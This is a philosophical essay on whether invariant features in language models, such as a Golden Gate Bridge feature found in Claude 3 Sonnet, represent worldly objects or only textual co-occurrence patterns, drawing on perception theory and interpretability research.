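Balthazar works this out for a toy visual system that faces two flat surfaces. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, so its reflectance is 1. Surface B is a middle grey with a reflectance of 0.5. The light that reaches the eye from a surface, its luminance $L$, is the light falling on the surface, $E$, times its reflectance $\rho$:

$$L = E \times \rho$$

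The system has access only to $L$. It treats the brightest region in view as white and scales the other region to match, so its estimate for surface A is

$$\hat{\rho}_A = \frac{L_A}{\max(L_A, L_B)}$$

and likewise for B. Under three kinds of lighting it does this:

| Lighting | Light on A, B | Luminance of A, B | Estimated reflectance of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even daylight | 6, 6 | 6, 3 | 1, 0.5 (right) |
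| Even but dimmer | 3, 3 | 3, 1.5 | 1, 0.5 (right) |
| Uneven | 3, 9 | 3, 4.5 | 0.67, 1 (wrong) |

When the daylight dims, both luminances halve but the system's estimates don't change, which is a modest kind of colour constancy. A system that used only luminance would classify A as white before the change and grey after it. Under the uneven light, B gets three times as much light as A, and the first system mistakes the grey surface for the white one.

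Every time the system correctly produced its "white" response, a white surface was present, but so was a region brighter than the rest of the scene. Schulte relied on the fact that no single luminance was present every time. But being the brightest region is a relation between luminances, and it is a property of the light rather than the surface. Balthazar calls this way of achieving constancy the proximal surrogate strategy. A proximal surrogate is a complex property of the stimulus itself that is present whenever the system successfully tracks the distal property.

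Under the uneven light, the system responds "white" to the brightest region, which has no white surface behind it, and fails to respond "white" to the surface that is white. So if anything, the response follows the surrogate, being the brightest region, more closely than it follows whiteness. Balthazar's argument requires only that the system have as much of a function to respond to the light as to the surface.

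The toy model is crude and would be wrong much of the time in natural scenes. Balthazar doesn't think this matters. Better models of colour constancy use more complicated properties of the stimulus, and some recent statistical ones use all the information in it, but all of them still compute their answers from the stimulus.

The replies to the long disjunction don't help much here either. Dretske replied that the list of stimuli has no fixed end, but "brightest region" isn't a list, and it already covers every luminance the system hasn't yet encountered.

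### From luminance to co-occurrence

For a language model, tokens correspond to luminances. They change completely between English and Chinese, but many relations between them don't. Suppose that English passages containing "Golden Gate Bridge" mention San Francisco two hundred times as often as English passages in general, and that Chinese passages containing "金門大橋" mention "舊金山" two hundred times as often as Chinese passages in general. The ratio is the same even though every token is different. Together with the ratios for the strait, the fog, the cables and a few thousand other things, it forms a profile of what tends to be mentioned alongside the name. A feature that responded to this profile would respond in both languages. It would also respond to a paraphrase that never names the bridge, since the paraphrase would mention most of the same things.

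On the sceptic's view, an invariant feature tracks this profile rather than the thing itself. Patterns of this kind are strong enough to support translation. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cites a result by Lample and colleagues, who translated between languages by aligning their word representations. They had no prior information about which words corresponded, so they had to rely on how words relate to each other within each language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports an argument by Anders Søgaard that such statistics are stable across languages and even across text and images. Søgaard concludes that a model can probably learn reference from raw text, but a sceptic can accept that the statistics are stable without accepting this conclusion.

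Photographs fit the same account. Engineers can train a model on pairs of images and captions by having it predict whether an image and a text belong together. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that pictures and passages with related content then end up with similar vectors because they tend to occur together in the training data. A photograph of the bridge would just be one more thing that tends to occur with the name.

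Text can mislead a feature much as uneven lighting misleads colour vision. A brochure for a replica of the Golden Gate Bridge has much of the profile but isn't about the bridge itself. A maintenance log that calls the bridge "the structure" and lists corroded rivets is about the bridge but has hardly any of the profile. If the feature fired on the brochure but not on the log, that is what we would expect if its content were the profile. It still wouldn't show that the profile is the content, because a state about the bridge that relied on the profile as its cue would make the same mistakes. Similarly, we don't conclude from a colour illusion that the person was seeing luminance ratios all along.

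The argument so far ends in a tie, and what follows from a tie depends on what we take as given. Balthazar treats it as a fact that visual experiences represent surfaces and not light, so the tie counts against Schulte's theory, which can't deliver that result. We can't take it as given that feature 31,164,353 is about a bridge, because the theory was supposed to establish that. For the feature, then, a tie leaves the claim unsupported unless something else favours the distant object.

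In animals, needs such as food, rather than invariance, tie representations to things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it in discussing Millikan, "Neither retinal images nor light reflected from prey feed a frog." A language model's training, as we saw with Burge, includes nothing like eating. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly observes that models acquire their representations by predicting text and not through "truth-governed inquiry". *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which defends the view that AI systems have contents, says we are right not to credit cats with thoughts about iPads, because cats evidently don't care about iPads. It is hard to see what in text prediction would count as caring about a bridge, beyond what people write about it.

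Even some optimists trace content to something other than invariance. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes Coelho Mollo and Millière as sympathetic to the idea that training on next-token prediction alone doesn't give a model functions that involve the world. They look to other sources, such as later training on human feedback. Landau and Keren likewise tie content to a system interacting with its environment and learning from the results.

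### Is a bridge more natural than a pattern?

Schulte breaks ties by preferring the most natural cause. This seems to favour the bridge, since it is a large piece of steel, while the profile consists of several thousand frequencies.

Balthazar considers the same reply for colour and rejects it. Schulte ties naturalness to not being disjunctive, and "being the brightest region" is relational but not disjunctive. Relations can also be perfectly natural, and philosophers who work on naturalness give the distance between two points as a standard example.

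The surface is also no less relational than the light. Photons of visible light have energies between about 1.77 and 3.1 electron volts. In many coloured materials, an electron absorbs a photon only if the photon's energy exactly matches the gap between the electron's level and a vacant one above it. If there is a vacant level 2 electron volts up, the electron absorbs photons of that energy, and the object sends back less light of that energy. If the only vacant level is 4 electron volts up, the electron absorbs no visible light. The colour therefore depends on a difference between two energies, and the surrogate is also a comparison between two energies. Balthazar sees no good reason to call one more natural than the other.

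This argument works less well for the Golden Gate Bridge, which is an object rather than a property like colour. The behaviour of electrons doesn't make the bridge a less natural object. If Schulte's rule is legitimate, the sceptic's argument probably fails, at least for features whose supposed content is a single physical thing.

Many features have no such object behind them. Piantadosi and Hill list expressions that mean something to us but have no obvious referent, such as "justice", "wit" and "perpetual motion machine". A feature for unicorns, the traditional example, would presumably respond to the English word, to the French "licorne", to "a horse with a single horn" and to a drawing. It could be as invariant as the bridge feature, but its invariance couldn't be explained by a constant object causing the words and drawings, because unicorns don't exist. If a profile of co-occurrence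 explains the invariance instead, the same explanation is available for the bridge feature.

A defender can answer that one effect may have two explanations, and that thoughts about unicorns get their content from thoughts about horses and horns. That may well be true, but a defender who gives this answer can no longer use invariance to tell the two features apart.

### The writer in between

Text raises a difficulty that vision doesn't, since a person chose to write each passage about the bridge. When a feature stays the same across different wordings, both the bridge and the topic have stayed the same too, so the invariance doesn't show which of them the feature represents.

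Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, observes that words are only loosely connected to their referents, since we often talk about things that are absent, past, future, merely possible or fictional. The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, but newspapers had discussed the proposal for years before that. If the feature responds to an article from 1925, it is responding to text that the finished bridge cannot have caused. The topic the writers were discussing is a better candidate than the bridge for a cause present in every case.

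Information theory gives a more general version of the point. Take passages of text only, and suppose that the bridge influences a passage only through its writer, and that the writer influences the feature only through the passage. Then

$$\text{info}(\text{feature; text}) \;\ge\; \text{info}(\text{feature; topic}) \;\ge\; \text{info}(\text{feature; bridge})$$

where "info" measures how much one thing tells us about another, "topic" is what the writer is discussing, and "bridge" is which bridge, if any, lies behind the passage. Information can be lost along the chain but never gained. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, make the same kind of argument about brains. A group of cells that responds to faces will correlate at least as well with things that merely look like faces, and better still with activity at an earlier stage of vision.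 By the standard of strongest correlation, the cells would represent other cells. Artiga and Sebastián find this absurd and conclude that we need the notion of function to reach the right distance. That is reasonable, but for a model that only predicts text, function seems to point back to the text.

Schulte's theory has another condition, which further weakens the bridge. He introduced it because of a problem in Karen Neander's answer to the distality problem. Neander holds that a toad's visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to worms, and not the other way round, so the toad's visual state is about the worm. In Schulte's counterexample, as Garson retells it, insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that need potassium snap at these insects only when they are red. Responding to red is a means of responding to potassium, so on Neander's account the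 toad's visual state would be about potassium. Schulte thinks this attributes too much to the toad's vision. Under his immediacy condition, a perceptual state is about the nearest of several equally natural causes, which here is the red colour.

For a passage of text the candidates, from nearest to farthest, are the profile of co-occurrence, the writer's topic and the bridge. The immediacy condition selects the profile if it is natural enough. Otherwise it selects the writer's topic, unless something disqualifies that too, in which case it selects the bridge. The topic is relational, because thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge takes countless forms in different people's brains, and the only short description of what these forms have in common mentions the bridge. One could try to disqualify the topic on that ground, but Balthazar has given reasons not to reject a candidate for being relational.

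Garson thinks the immediacy condition doesn't belong in a solution to the distality problem. Redness and potassium are both properties of the insect, so the toad's state is about the insect either way, and only the vertical problem of which property it represents is left. The potassium example gives us no reason to apply the condition to the writer and the bridge, because they are two different things. Without the condition, the content doesn't have to stop at the writer, but we still have no reason to think it extends to the bridge.

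Dretske's doorbell example also provides a test that might decide the matter. He used it to explain why we hear the bell and not the button, even though the sound carries information about both. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes the explanation from his 1981 book. If the wires short-circuit so that the bell rings at random, the sound still carries information about the bell but none about the button. The information about the button depended on the link between button and bell, so we primarily represent the bell.

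In Dretske's doorbell comparison, the bridge corresponds to the button and the writer's topic to the bell. Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge were a hoax that journalists had kept up for ninety years. A feature learned only from text would still track what they wrote about, even though no bridge existed. By Dretske's test, the feature therefore primarily represents the writer's topic and only secondarily the bridge.

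Dretske saw that the same test could move the content further inwards, from the bell to the eardrum, and he used constancy to block this. The eardrum vibrates differently on different occasions, while the bell stays the same. Constancy across passages rules out wording in the same way, because no particular wording is there every time. It can't rule out the writer, whose topic stays fixed while the wording varies. For that, we would need cases in which the model gets information about the bridge without anyone discussing it. Pictures from an unattended camera are the obvious place to look.

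A natural reply is that people, too, often know of things only through what others have said or written. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* gives the example of Aristotle, whom we can think about even though our only contact with him is through historical texts and testimony. Mandelkern and Linzen relied on similar chains of speakers to connect a model's words with the world. On this view, having a writer between the model and the world doesn't prevent the model's words from being about things.

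This seems right about people, and it may be right about models. But a relay works just as well for someone who has met the name once as for someone who can recognise the thing under fifty descriptions. The reply therefore defends the claim that the feature is about the bridge without relying on invariance.

### The octopus

Much of the sceptical position goes back to a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, which Williams retells, two English speakers on separate desert islands talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and it learns to predict which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in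 much the way the other would have. The islander uses "coconut" to talk about coconuts, but the octopus has never connected that signal with any object. If someone put a coconut in front of it, its skill with the word wouldn't help it identify the object.

Williams points out that Bender and Koller asked whether a model understands expressions, not what its internal states represent. Their octopus story still applies to representation, and it can be extended to cover invariance. Suppose the islanders switch between English and Chinese. A clever octopus might well form a single internal state for both words for coconut, because this would improve its predictions, but it would be no better at finding a coconut on the beach.

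Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. Their main example is a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. We can't have considered all these referents in advance, yet we know what a stamp is because we know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. A model can learn relations like these from text, since human concepts produced the text. In the same way, an astronomer can infer a theory of gravity from the motion of the moon, because gravity produced the motion.

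Piantadosi and Hill's account is a good reply to the claim that models have no meaning at all, but it does very little to show that invariant features are about things. They treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept, and reference is the aspect in dispute. Someone who doubts that features are about things could accept the whole account and say that a feature's content is its place among the model's other states.

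Other replies since 2020 concern what can be learned from text. Xie and Alanwar cite a formal result by William Merrill and colleagues. If a language is transparent enough, in a technical sense, a learner can learn to emulate its meanings from the assertions people make in it. This can become uncomputable when the same expression can take different values in different contexts, as "the bridge" and many other expressions in natural languages do. The result therefore gives some support to both sides. Ellie Pavlick, whom they also cite, thinks it is premature to object that models lack grounding until researchers have characterised what happens inside them.

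Some of what researchers have found inside language models looks like a map of the world. Williams describes work by Abdou and colleagues (2021), who compared the activity that colour words produce in several language models with a standard three-dimensional scheme of colours and found a modest but statistically significant match. Gurnee and Tegmark could read off the dates of events and the locations of landmarks from a model's activity. But the fact that a model's states are arranged like colours does not by itself show that they are about colours.

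Williams cautions that such correspondences are easy to find, because many structures resemble each other in some respect, and that a correspondence with the world may be a by-product of one with text. People write about violet and purple in similar ways because the colours look similar. A model that has learned only which words people use in similar ways will then place the two close together without representing colours. This is the proximal surrogate problem again, applied to a whole map instead of a single state. Williams nevertheless thinks that text-only models might represent the world. To do so, they would have to exploit the correspondence with the world in a way that explains their success at some task. A closer match would not by itself show that they do.

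### What the sceptic has to concede

Calling the bridge feature "only a category of text" shouldn't make it seem less significant. The category includes English and Chinese names, a description with no name in it and a photograph, so it is neither a word nor a set of strings. With the photograph, it is hardly even a category of text. The phrase is literally true of other features in language models, such as those for grammar and for counting characters. For the bridge feature, the sceptic has to grant that the model sorts its inputs by subject, much as a librarian would, and that older descriptions of these systems as matching surface patterns of words miss this.

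Xie and Alanwar offer one way to keep the position while granting that much. They compare a language to a codebook that speakers share, with words as its entries. Text contains the entries and their relations to one another, but what an entry stands for has to come from the senses. A model trained on text could therefore recover nearly all of the codebook's structure without learning what the entries stand for. Someone blind from birth learns from language how animals look, and agrees with sighted people on most points but differs on colour. This example also counts against the position, though, because that person can still think about the animals, as Helen Keller could about clouds.

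A more awkward problem for the sceptic is saying what the category is. Balthazar's argument is convincing largely because we can describe the surrogate, the brightest region in view, without mentioning white surfaces. The co-occurrence profile is so far only a sketch of such a description. If we define the category as passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, we have used the bridge to define it. If we define it as whatever activates the feature, the feature can never misrepresent anything and so, on the common view, doesn't represent anything either. The sceptic needs a description that mentions only text and images and predicts the feature's responses, including apparent mistakes, at least as well as "this is about the bridge" does.

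## The case that content depends on something other than invariance

Suppose a model's training text mentions an obscure village, Ormley, in only one sentence. Someone then adds a Chinese translation of that sentence and retrains the model, and the village's feature now responds to both versions. If invariance is what makes features about things, the translation has brought this feature closer to being about Ormley, even though neither the village nor anyone's dealings with it have changed.

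Philosophers who take the third position think that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to be about a thing. They disagree about what determines its content.

### Does distance matter?

Adams and Maher compare perceptual constancy with shivering. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body's core temperature has fallen too low, and it can go wrong, since an animal can shiver when its temperature hasn't fallen too low. Seeing a table as square also has the function of indicating something and can also go wrong. But Burge counts only seeing the table as square as a representation, supposedly because the table is out in the world, whereas shivering indicates a state of the animal's own body.

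Adams and Maher reconstruct the reasoning in three steps: a state with the function of indicating something distant separates what belongs to the world from what belongs to the perceiver; this amounts to telling reality from appearance; and whatever can do that can be accurate or inaccurate. They reject the second step. The retinal image is as real as the table, and it isn't an appearance, because an appearance represents things as being a certain way and Burge agrees that retinal images represent nothing. So the visual system distinguishes two real things, one near and one far, and it is unclear why responding to the far one should make accuracy possible.

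The fact that a feature can make mistakes does not show that it is about the bridge rather than text. A feature for a category of text can make mistakes too. It might respond to a list of unrelated search terms that happens to contain "strait", "fog" and "suspension", which would be a mistake by a standard that concerns only text.

Adams and Maher offered the sphere as evidence that variation in the stimulus doesn't determine whether a state has content either. The example is weaker than it looks because a sphere's image grows as you approach. A defender of Burge could also say that the Ormley feature shares in a model's general ability to recognise names across languages. But on Schulte's version of the theory, which suits language models best, a constancy counts only if it was in use during selection. Ormley's name had a single surface form in the original training text, so on this version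 the feature gains no content from invariance.

### Under-constancy and self-correction

Constancy is rarely perfect. We often see an object's size as a compromise between its real size and the size that its image suggests, which vision scientists call under-constancy. A simple way to write this is

$$\text{perceived size} = k\,S + (1-k)\,S_0$$

where $S$ is the real size, $S_0$ is the size that the image alone would suggest, and $k$ is 1 for perfect constancy. If $k$ is 0.8, a person 180 cm tall whose image alone suggests 60 cm will look 156 cm tall. Schulte wrote that frogs respond to the real size of objects and not to the size of retinal stimuli. Adams and Maher reply that this is true only some of the time. Features may fall short of full invariance in a similar way.

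The imperfection itself doesn't worry Adams and Maher. What matters to them is that the mechanism can't do anything about it. Their argument builds on the philosopher John Haugeland's distinction between original and derivative content:

1. Some things borrow their content. A secret signal means whatever two people agreed that it would mean. Borrowing has to end somewhere, so something must have content of its own.
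2. A system has content of its own only if it can change its behaviour in response to being wrong. A window that ought to be shut can't shut itself, so it answers to that standard only through someone else.
3. A constancy mechanism can't change its behaviour in response to under-constancy.
4. So a constancy mechanism, taken by itself, has at most borrowed content.

The second step requires only that a system be able to correct itself, not that it be accurate or correct every error. Adams and Maher also accept that a constancy mechanism can contribute to original content as part of a larger system. Adult vervet monkeys may punish infants that give a false alarm call and reward those that give a correct one, although the evidence is disputed. If they do, a young vervet's visual experiences belong to a system that is subject to a standard of accuracy. Burge complains that rival theories over-intellectualise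 perception by requiring perceivers to represent the conditions under which they would be right, but the vervet example suggests that self-correction doesn't require perceivers to do this.

Neither the bridge feature nor the Ormley feature meets this standard, because neither can correct itself, however many languages it responds to. The training procedure corrects the network from outside, for predicting the wrong token. A complete model in conversation comes closer to meeting the standard. If it mistakes a brochure about a replica for one about the Golden Gate Bridge and a user objects, it can change its answer, much as a young vervet might change its call.

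The main difficulty is that a model can correct an answer only if something already makes it wrong, and the ability to revise the answer doesn't explain what that is. The distality problem also remains, because the user's objection gives the model only more text, and the revision might bring its answer into line with the bridge or only with the conversation. Self-correction may well be necessary for original content, but it doesn't show whether that content is about things in the world or about the model's input.

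### Stability that comes cheaply

Burge takes constancies to be the sign that the visual system is solving the underdetermination problem with the help of assumptions about the environment. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr object in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content* that constancy doesn't coincide with solving the problem in this way.

But consider how we see that something is near. Our eyes turn inward until both point at it. If the eyes are a distance $b$ apart and the angle between their lines of sight is $\gamma$, a point straight ahead lies at the distance

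$$d = \frac{b}{2\tan(\gamma/2)}$$

If the eyes are 6.5 cm apart and their lines of sight meet at an angle of 7.4°, the point they are looking at is about 50 cm away. The brain has information about how the eyes are turned, so it can work out this distance by geometry, without assumptions about what the environment is usually like.

Burge nevertheless treats this as a clear case of perception. He says there may be nothing where the two lines meet, so the stimulus doesn't guarantee an object. He also describes a "distance constancy", in which a red circle, a blue square and a moving black body can all look equally far away. Ganson and colleagues reply that the distance to the meeting point is still fully determined, whether or not anything is there. They also think that counting the second case as constancy makes constancy too easy to achieve. A drinker can go on tasting juniper in a gin through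 barely noticeable dilutions, yet Burge denies that there are any constancies of smell.

A fruit fly presents the opposite problem. It turns with the movement of its surroundings, so it has to separate that movement from the one its own turning produces. Its motor signals can supply the missing information. Burge says similar cases involve "computation without representation", so he has to deny that this is a genuine constancy. Ganson and colleagues call that denial ad hoc.

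Equal responses to different names don't by themselves show that a feature is about the thing named. A feature might respond equally to "Golden Gate Bridge" in capitals and in lower case because the network has learned that the two strings are interchangeable. The network could learn the same about the bridge's English and Chinese names.

Ganson and colleagues also argue, following Dretske, that a state can have content that does nothing to explain behaviour. The bacterium E. coli moves away from water that its sensors register as too warm. If its surroundings changed so that the same sensor state now accompanied a good temperature, it would still move away. A rat that has learned to follow white walls to food would stop following them if the food stopped appearing, so its behaviour, unlike the bacterium's, depends on what its state indicates. Burge agrees that content can fail to explain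 behaviour. According to the review of *Origins of Objectivity*, he holds that ascribing accuracy conditions to things like plants is trivial and explains nothing. He thinks content starts to explain behaviour where there are constancies, but Ganson and colleagues point out that a fixed instinct can use a constancy and still be as insensitive to content as the bacterium.

A trained model whose weights no longer change resembles the bacterium in this respect. If San Francisco gave the bridge's name to another bridge tomorrow, the feature would keep responding as before unless the model's input mentioned the change. During training the model was more like the rat, since different training text would have led it to respond differently. If this test is right, we should look for a feature's content in how the model learned. Burge doubts that content can begin with learning, because he thinks the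 relevant kinds of learning already involve representation.

### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière have worked out an answer of this kind for language models:

1. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state has the function of carrying it.
2. People who deal with the world wrote the training text, so a model's states can carry information about the world indirectly. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium are indirect in the same way.
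3. Training gives states functions, because it keeps the ones that help the model to meet its objective.
4. If meeting the objective depends on how the world is, some states acquire the function of carrying information about the world.
5. Those states represent things in the world, and the model's outputs get their meaning from them.

The fourth step needs the most support. The clearest case is preference tuning, a late stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers and an automatic procedure makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. Suppose the judges care only about truth, and one answer says the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 while the other says 1947. Both are fluent, and the first is better only because the bridge did open in 1937, so training rewards states that help the model get such facts right.

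Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about the earlier stage, in which the model only predicts text, but in the current version of their paper they argue that it too can sometimes give a model functions that involve the world. There are far more ways to describe situations than situations to describe. If a hundred facts each appear in a thousand wordings, a network can store a hundred thousand sentences, or it can form states for the hundred facts and learn how people word them. The second strategy takes much less capacity, so training should favour it.

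Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from written records of games. It received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but researchers found directions in its activity that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they altered the activity so that a tile changed sides, the network's predictions changed to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking the board. They expect this only in limited domains, because most writing, unlike a game, has no fixed rules.

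Preference tuning could give the Ormley feature a function that involves the world if judges rewarded true answers about the village, even if the feature responded to only one surface form. The bridge feature could respond perfectly across languages and still lack such a function. Training on prediction alone separates the two features more, because forming a state for a fact saves nothing if the fact has only one wording.

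Coelho Mollo and Millière use two imaginary models to show why history matters. The first is trained in the usual way. The second starts with random weights that match the first model's exactly by chance. Its features would respond to every language and picture just as the first model's do, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that they would represent nothing, because no training had selected them. In a variant, the second model is trained only on text prediction and reaches the same weights by luck. Any states that owed their content to preference tuning in the first model would lack that content in the second.

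If we accept these verdicts, present invariance isn't sufficient for content. But Schulte and Dretske could accept them, because they also require a history of selection or learning. The disagreement is about whether invariance has to be part of that history.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also hold that multimodality, the ability to handle pictures as well as text, is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. To show that it isn't sufficient, they use CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. Its training objective was only to pair the right items, so they doubt that its states acquired any further function. In systems such as LLaVA, engineers attach an image encoder to an existing language model, and the combination inherits whatever content the language model already had. Directing a robot doesn't help a language model represent the world either, unless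 success or failure in the physical world changes the model's training. On this view, the bridge feature's response to photographs, which looked like the best evidence that the feature is about the bridge, does nothing by itself to give it that content.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* makes two objections. The first is that preference tuning is a marginal procedure, so it would be odd if it determined whether a model has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière seem right to answer that how impressive a system is and whether its states have content are separate questions, since many simple animals have states with content. The second objection is that a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words stood for nothing would plausibly predict it very well, so good prediction doesn't show that a model has functions that involve the world.

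Preference tuning also has a version of the distality problem. Most judges have never checked first-hand when the bridge opened. They read the answers, perhaps look up the date, and pick one. Training therefore rewards answers that the judges approve of, and their approval depends on the bridge only through what other people have written. If we say that the function concerns the truth because the judges were aiming at the truth, then the judges' aims fix the content, and it becomes harder to say that the model has that content independently of how people interpret it. Some robots learn from physical success, which avoids this problem better.

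### The history of words

Mandelkern and Linzen don't need training to give a model any particular function. Their argument, which we met in connection with Peano, runs as follows:

1. A name refers to something because its use goes back through other people's uses to that thing. The speaker needn't have met the thing or believe anything true about it.
2. The words in a model's training text have such histories, so the model doesn't receive bare form.
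3. If a model belongs to our community of speakers in the right way, its own uses of words continue those histories.
4. So its words refer.

They support the first step with Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both use the word "water" and believe the same things about the liquid. Yet our word refers to H₂O and theirs to XYZ, because those are the liquids each group has used the word for.

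The story also applies to models. Suppose engineers on each planet train a model on text written before chemistry developed. The texts match word for word, so the models could be identical, including a "water" feature that responds in the same way to every language and paraphrase. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the word "water" refers to H₂O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's. Invariance can't explain this difference in reference, because the two features are equally invariant. *Making AI Intelligible* argues more generally that reference doesn't depend on how a symbol fits into a network's calculations.

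Burge may be closer to this view than his emphasis on constancy suggests. He defended a similar kind of externalism about meaning in the 1970s. In *Reply to Rescorla and Peacocke*, the first contribution Burge (2014) lists for his book is the view that the nature of a perceptual state depends on relations. So even for Burge, constancy shows at most that a state represents something, and we need relations to the environment to explain what it represents.

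On the historical view, a model can refer to Ormley after one sentence, just as Mandelkern and Linzen's student can refer to Peano. Fifty wordings in ten languages wouldn't make the reference any more secure. The view also accounts for the word "unicorn" better than invariance does, since the word's history doesn't lead back to an animal.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave the third step open. They answer the objection that borrowing a name requires an intention by arguing that the intention can't be very demanding, since small children refer to things without thinking about reference. To show how little contact with the world a speaker may need, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to converse normally, we would probably accept that his words referred to things outside the chamber.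 But Izzy has a human brain, so it isn't obvious that our judgement about him carries over to a model.

The larger gap is still between words and features. Perhaps a feature inherits its content from the words that it responds to and makes more probable. This is simple for the Ormley feature, which is tied to one name. But the bridge feature also responds, more weakly, to other San Francisco landmarks, whose names have different histories, so we would need a rule for deciding which history counts. Coelho Mollo and Millière would reverse this explanation, with the words getting their meaning from the model's internal states.

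The structural correspondence between a model's states and the world that Williams discusses is one more proposed source of content.

### Invariance as evidence

On all of these views, invariance can still be evidence about a feature, just as look and taste were evidence of water, but the views differ on what it is evidence of.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of prediction gives it the clearest role, although they don't draw the connection themselves. A network that stored sentences separately would have little reason to respond to different wordings in the same way. A network that formed a state for what the wordings have in common would respond to them alike. Suppose we guess that invariance has a probability of 0.9 if the network did the second and 0.05 if it did the first. Then observing it favours the second by

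$$\frac{0.9}{0.05} = 18$$

to 1. But the thing in common could be the bridge or the topic that the writers had in mind, and we have no reason to give invariance a different probability in those two cases. That ratio is close to 1. Othello-GPT is a better case because the researchers already knew the rules that had generated the text, and could compare the network's states with the board.

On Adams and Maher's account, invariance might show that a model has some of what it needs to correct itself. Suppose a model answers in English that a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge, and in Chinese that it is about a replica. By comparing the two answers, the model could detect that one of them was wrong. The comparison is useful only because the answers ought to agree, so a model that usually gives the same answer in both languages is better able to detect when it doesn't. The model would still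 have to make the comparison and act on it, and a stable feature alone does neither.

If the history of words determines content, invariance can help us work out which history a feature belongs to. A feature that responds strongly to "Golden Gate Bridge" and "金門大橋", and weakly to the names of other bridges, is more likely to get its content from those two names, whose histories both trace back to that bridge. But we can draw this conclusion only because we already know what the names refer to. If we found the same pattern in an undeciphered script, we could infer that two expressions were related, but not that either named a bridge.

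## How far features stay the same across languages, scripts and wordings

The argument that features are about things assumes that the bridge feature responds to many surface forms of the bridge and to little else. All three positions have so far accepted this assumption, which requires the feature to be both specific and sensitive. The feature is specific if the text is about the bridge whenever the feature is active, and sensitive if the feature is active whenever the text is about the bridge. Invariance mainly concerns sensitivity, which is much harder to measure than specificity.

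### Two features in Claude 3 Sonnet

When Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, they had another model grade the specificity of its Golden Gate Bridge feature, but they only spot-checked the feature's sensitivity. They gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in various languages, after removing any English in brackets. In all their examples, which are in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, the bridge feature was the most active feature on average.

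That result is striking because around 12 million other features could have come first. But the test is easy, because the opening sentence of an encyclopaedia article names the bridge and then mentions much of what people usually mention along with it. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble measuring sensitivity rigorously, because it is hard to produce unbiased text about a concept. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label, in which case it will correctly be inactive on some passages that fit the label.

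*Scaling Monosemanticity* tests whether one feature represents code errors in general. The feature became active on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme, two programming languages that look quite different, so it was not specific to Python. It stayed inactive when "rihgt" appeared in an English request for walking directions, so it was not a feature for typos in any text. Nor was it limited to typos in code, because it also responded to a division by zero and to a function called with an invalid input. Setting the feature to three times its highest natural value made the model produce an error message for a program that had no error.

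This design is better than adding languages one at a time because each test rules out a specific alternative. The feature also meets both requirements of constancy in a small way, though only within text, since it responds similarly to quite different strings and differently to the same string.

Most code features didn't generalise this far. Some that responded to Python also responded to related languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. The code-error feature was the only concrete example Templeton and colleagues had found of a feature that spans many programming languages.

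### Features shared between languages

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answers when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. The same core features for smallness and for opposites become active each time. They trigger a concept of largeness, which the model then expresses in the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question used. So these features also have the same effect in all three languages, which is a stronger finding than shared activity alone.

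The proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This supports the view that training favours a single state for each concept. But it doesn't fit Coelho Mollo and Millière's explanation that such states save capacity, because a smaller model has less capacity to spare and so should share more. Perhaps the smaller model hadn't learned each language well enough to represent what they have in common, in which case saving capacity is only part of the explanation.

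Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, revisited these results and found that the overlap between languages rises with the length of the text. This could be due to noise, such as weak activations unrelated to meaning, or to the model building a fuller representation as it processes more text. To test these explanations, they compared the first and last sentences of paragraphs in English and French. The last sentences shared more features across the two languages than the first sentences did. When the paragraphs were unrelated, the last sentences shared fewer features than the first, as we would expect if later features depend more on what a paragraph is about. They ask readers to treat this result as preliminary.

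If they are right, a brief mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in a short message is a harder test of invariance than a whole article about it. The same is true on the textual reading, because a longer text contains more of the words that usually accompany the name.

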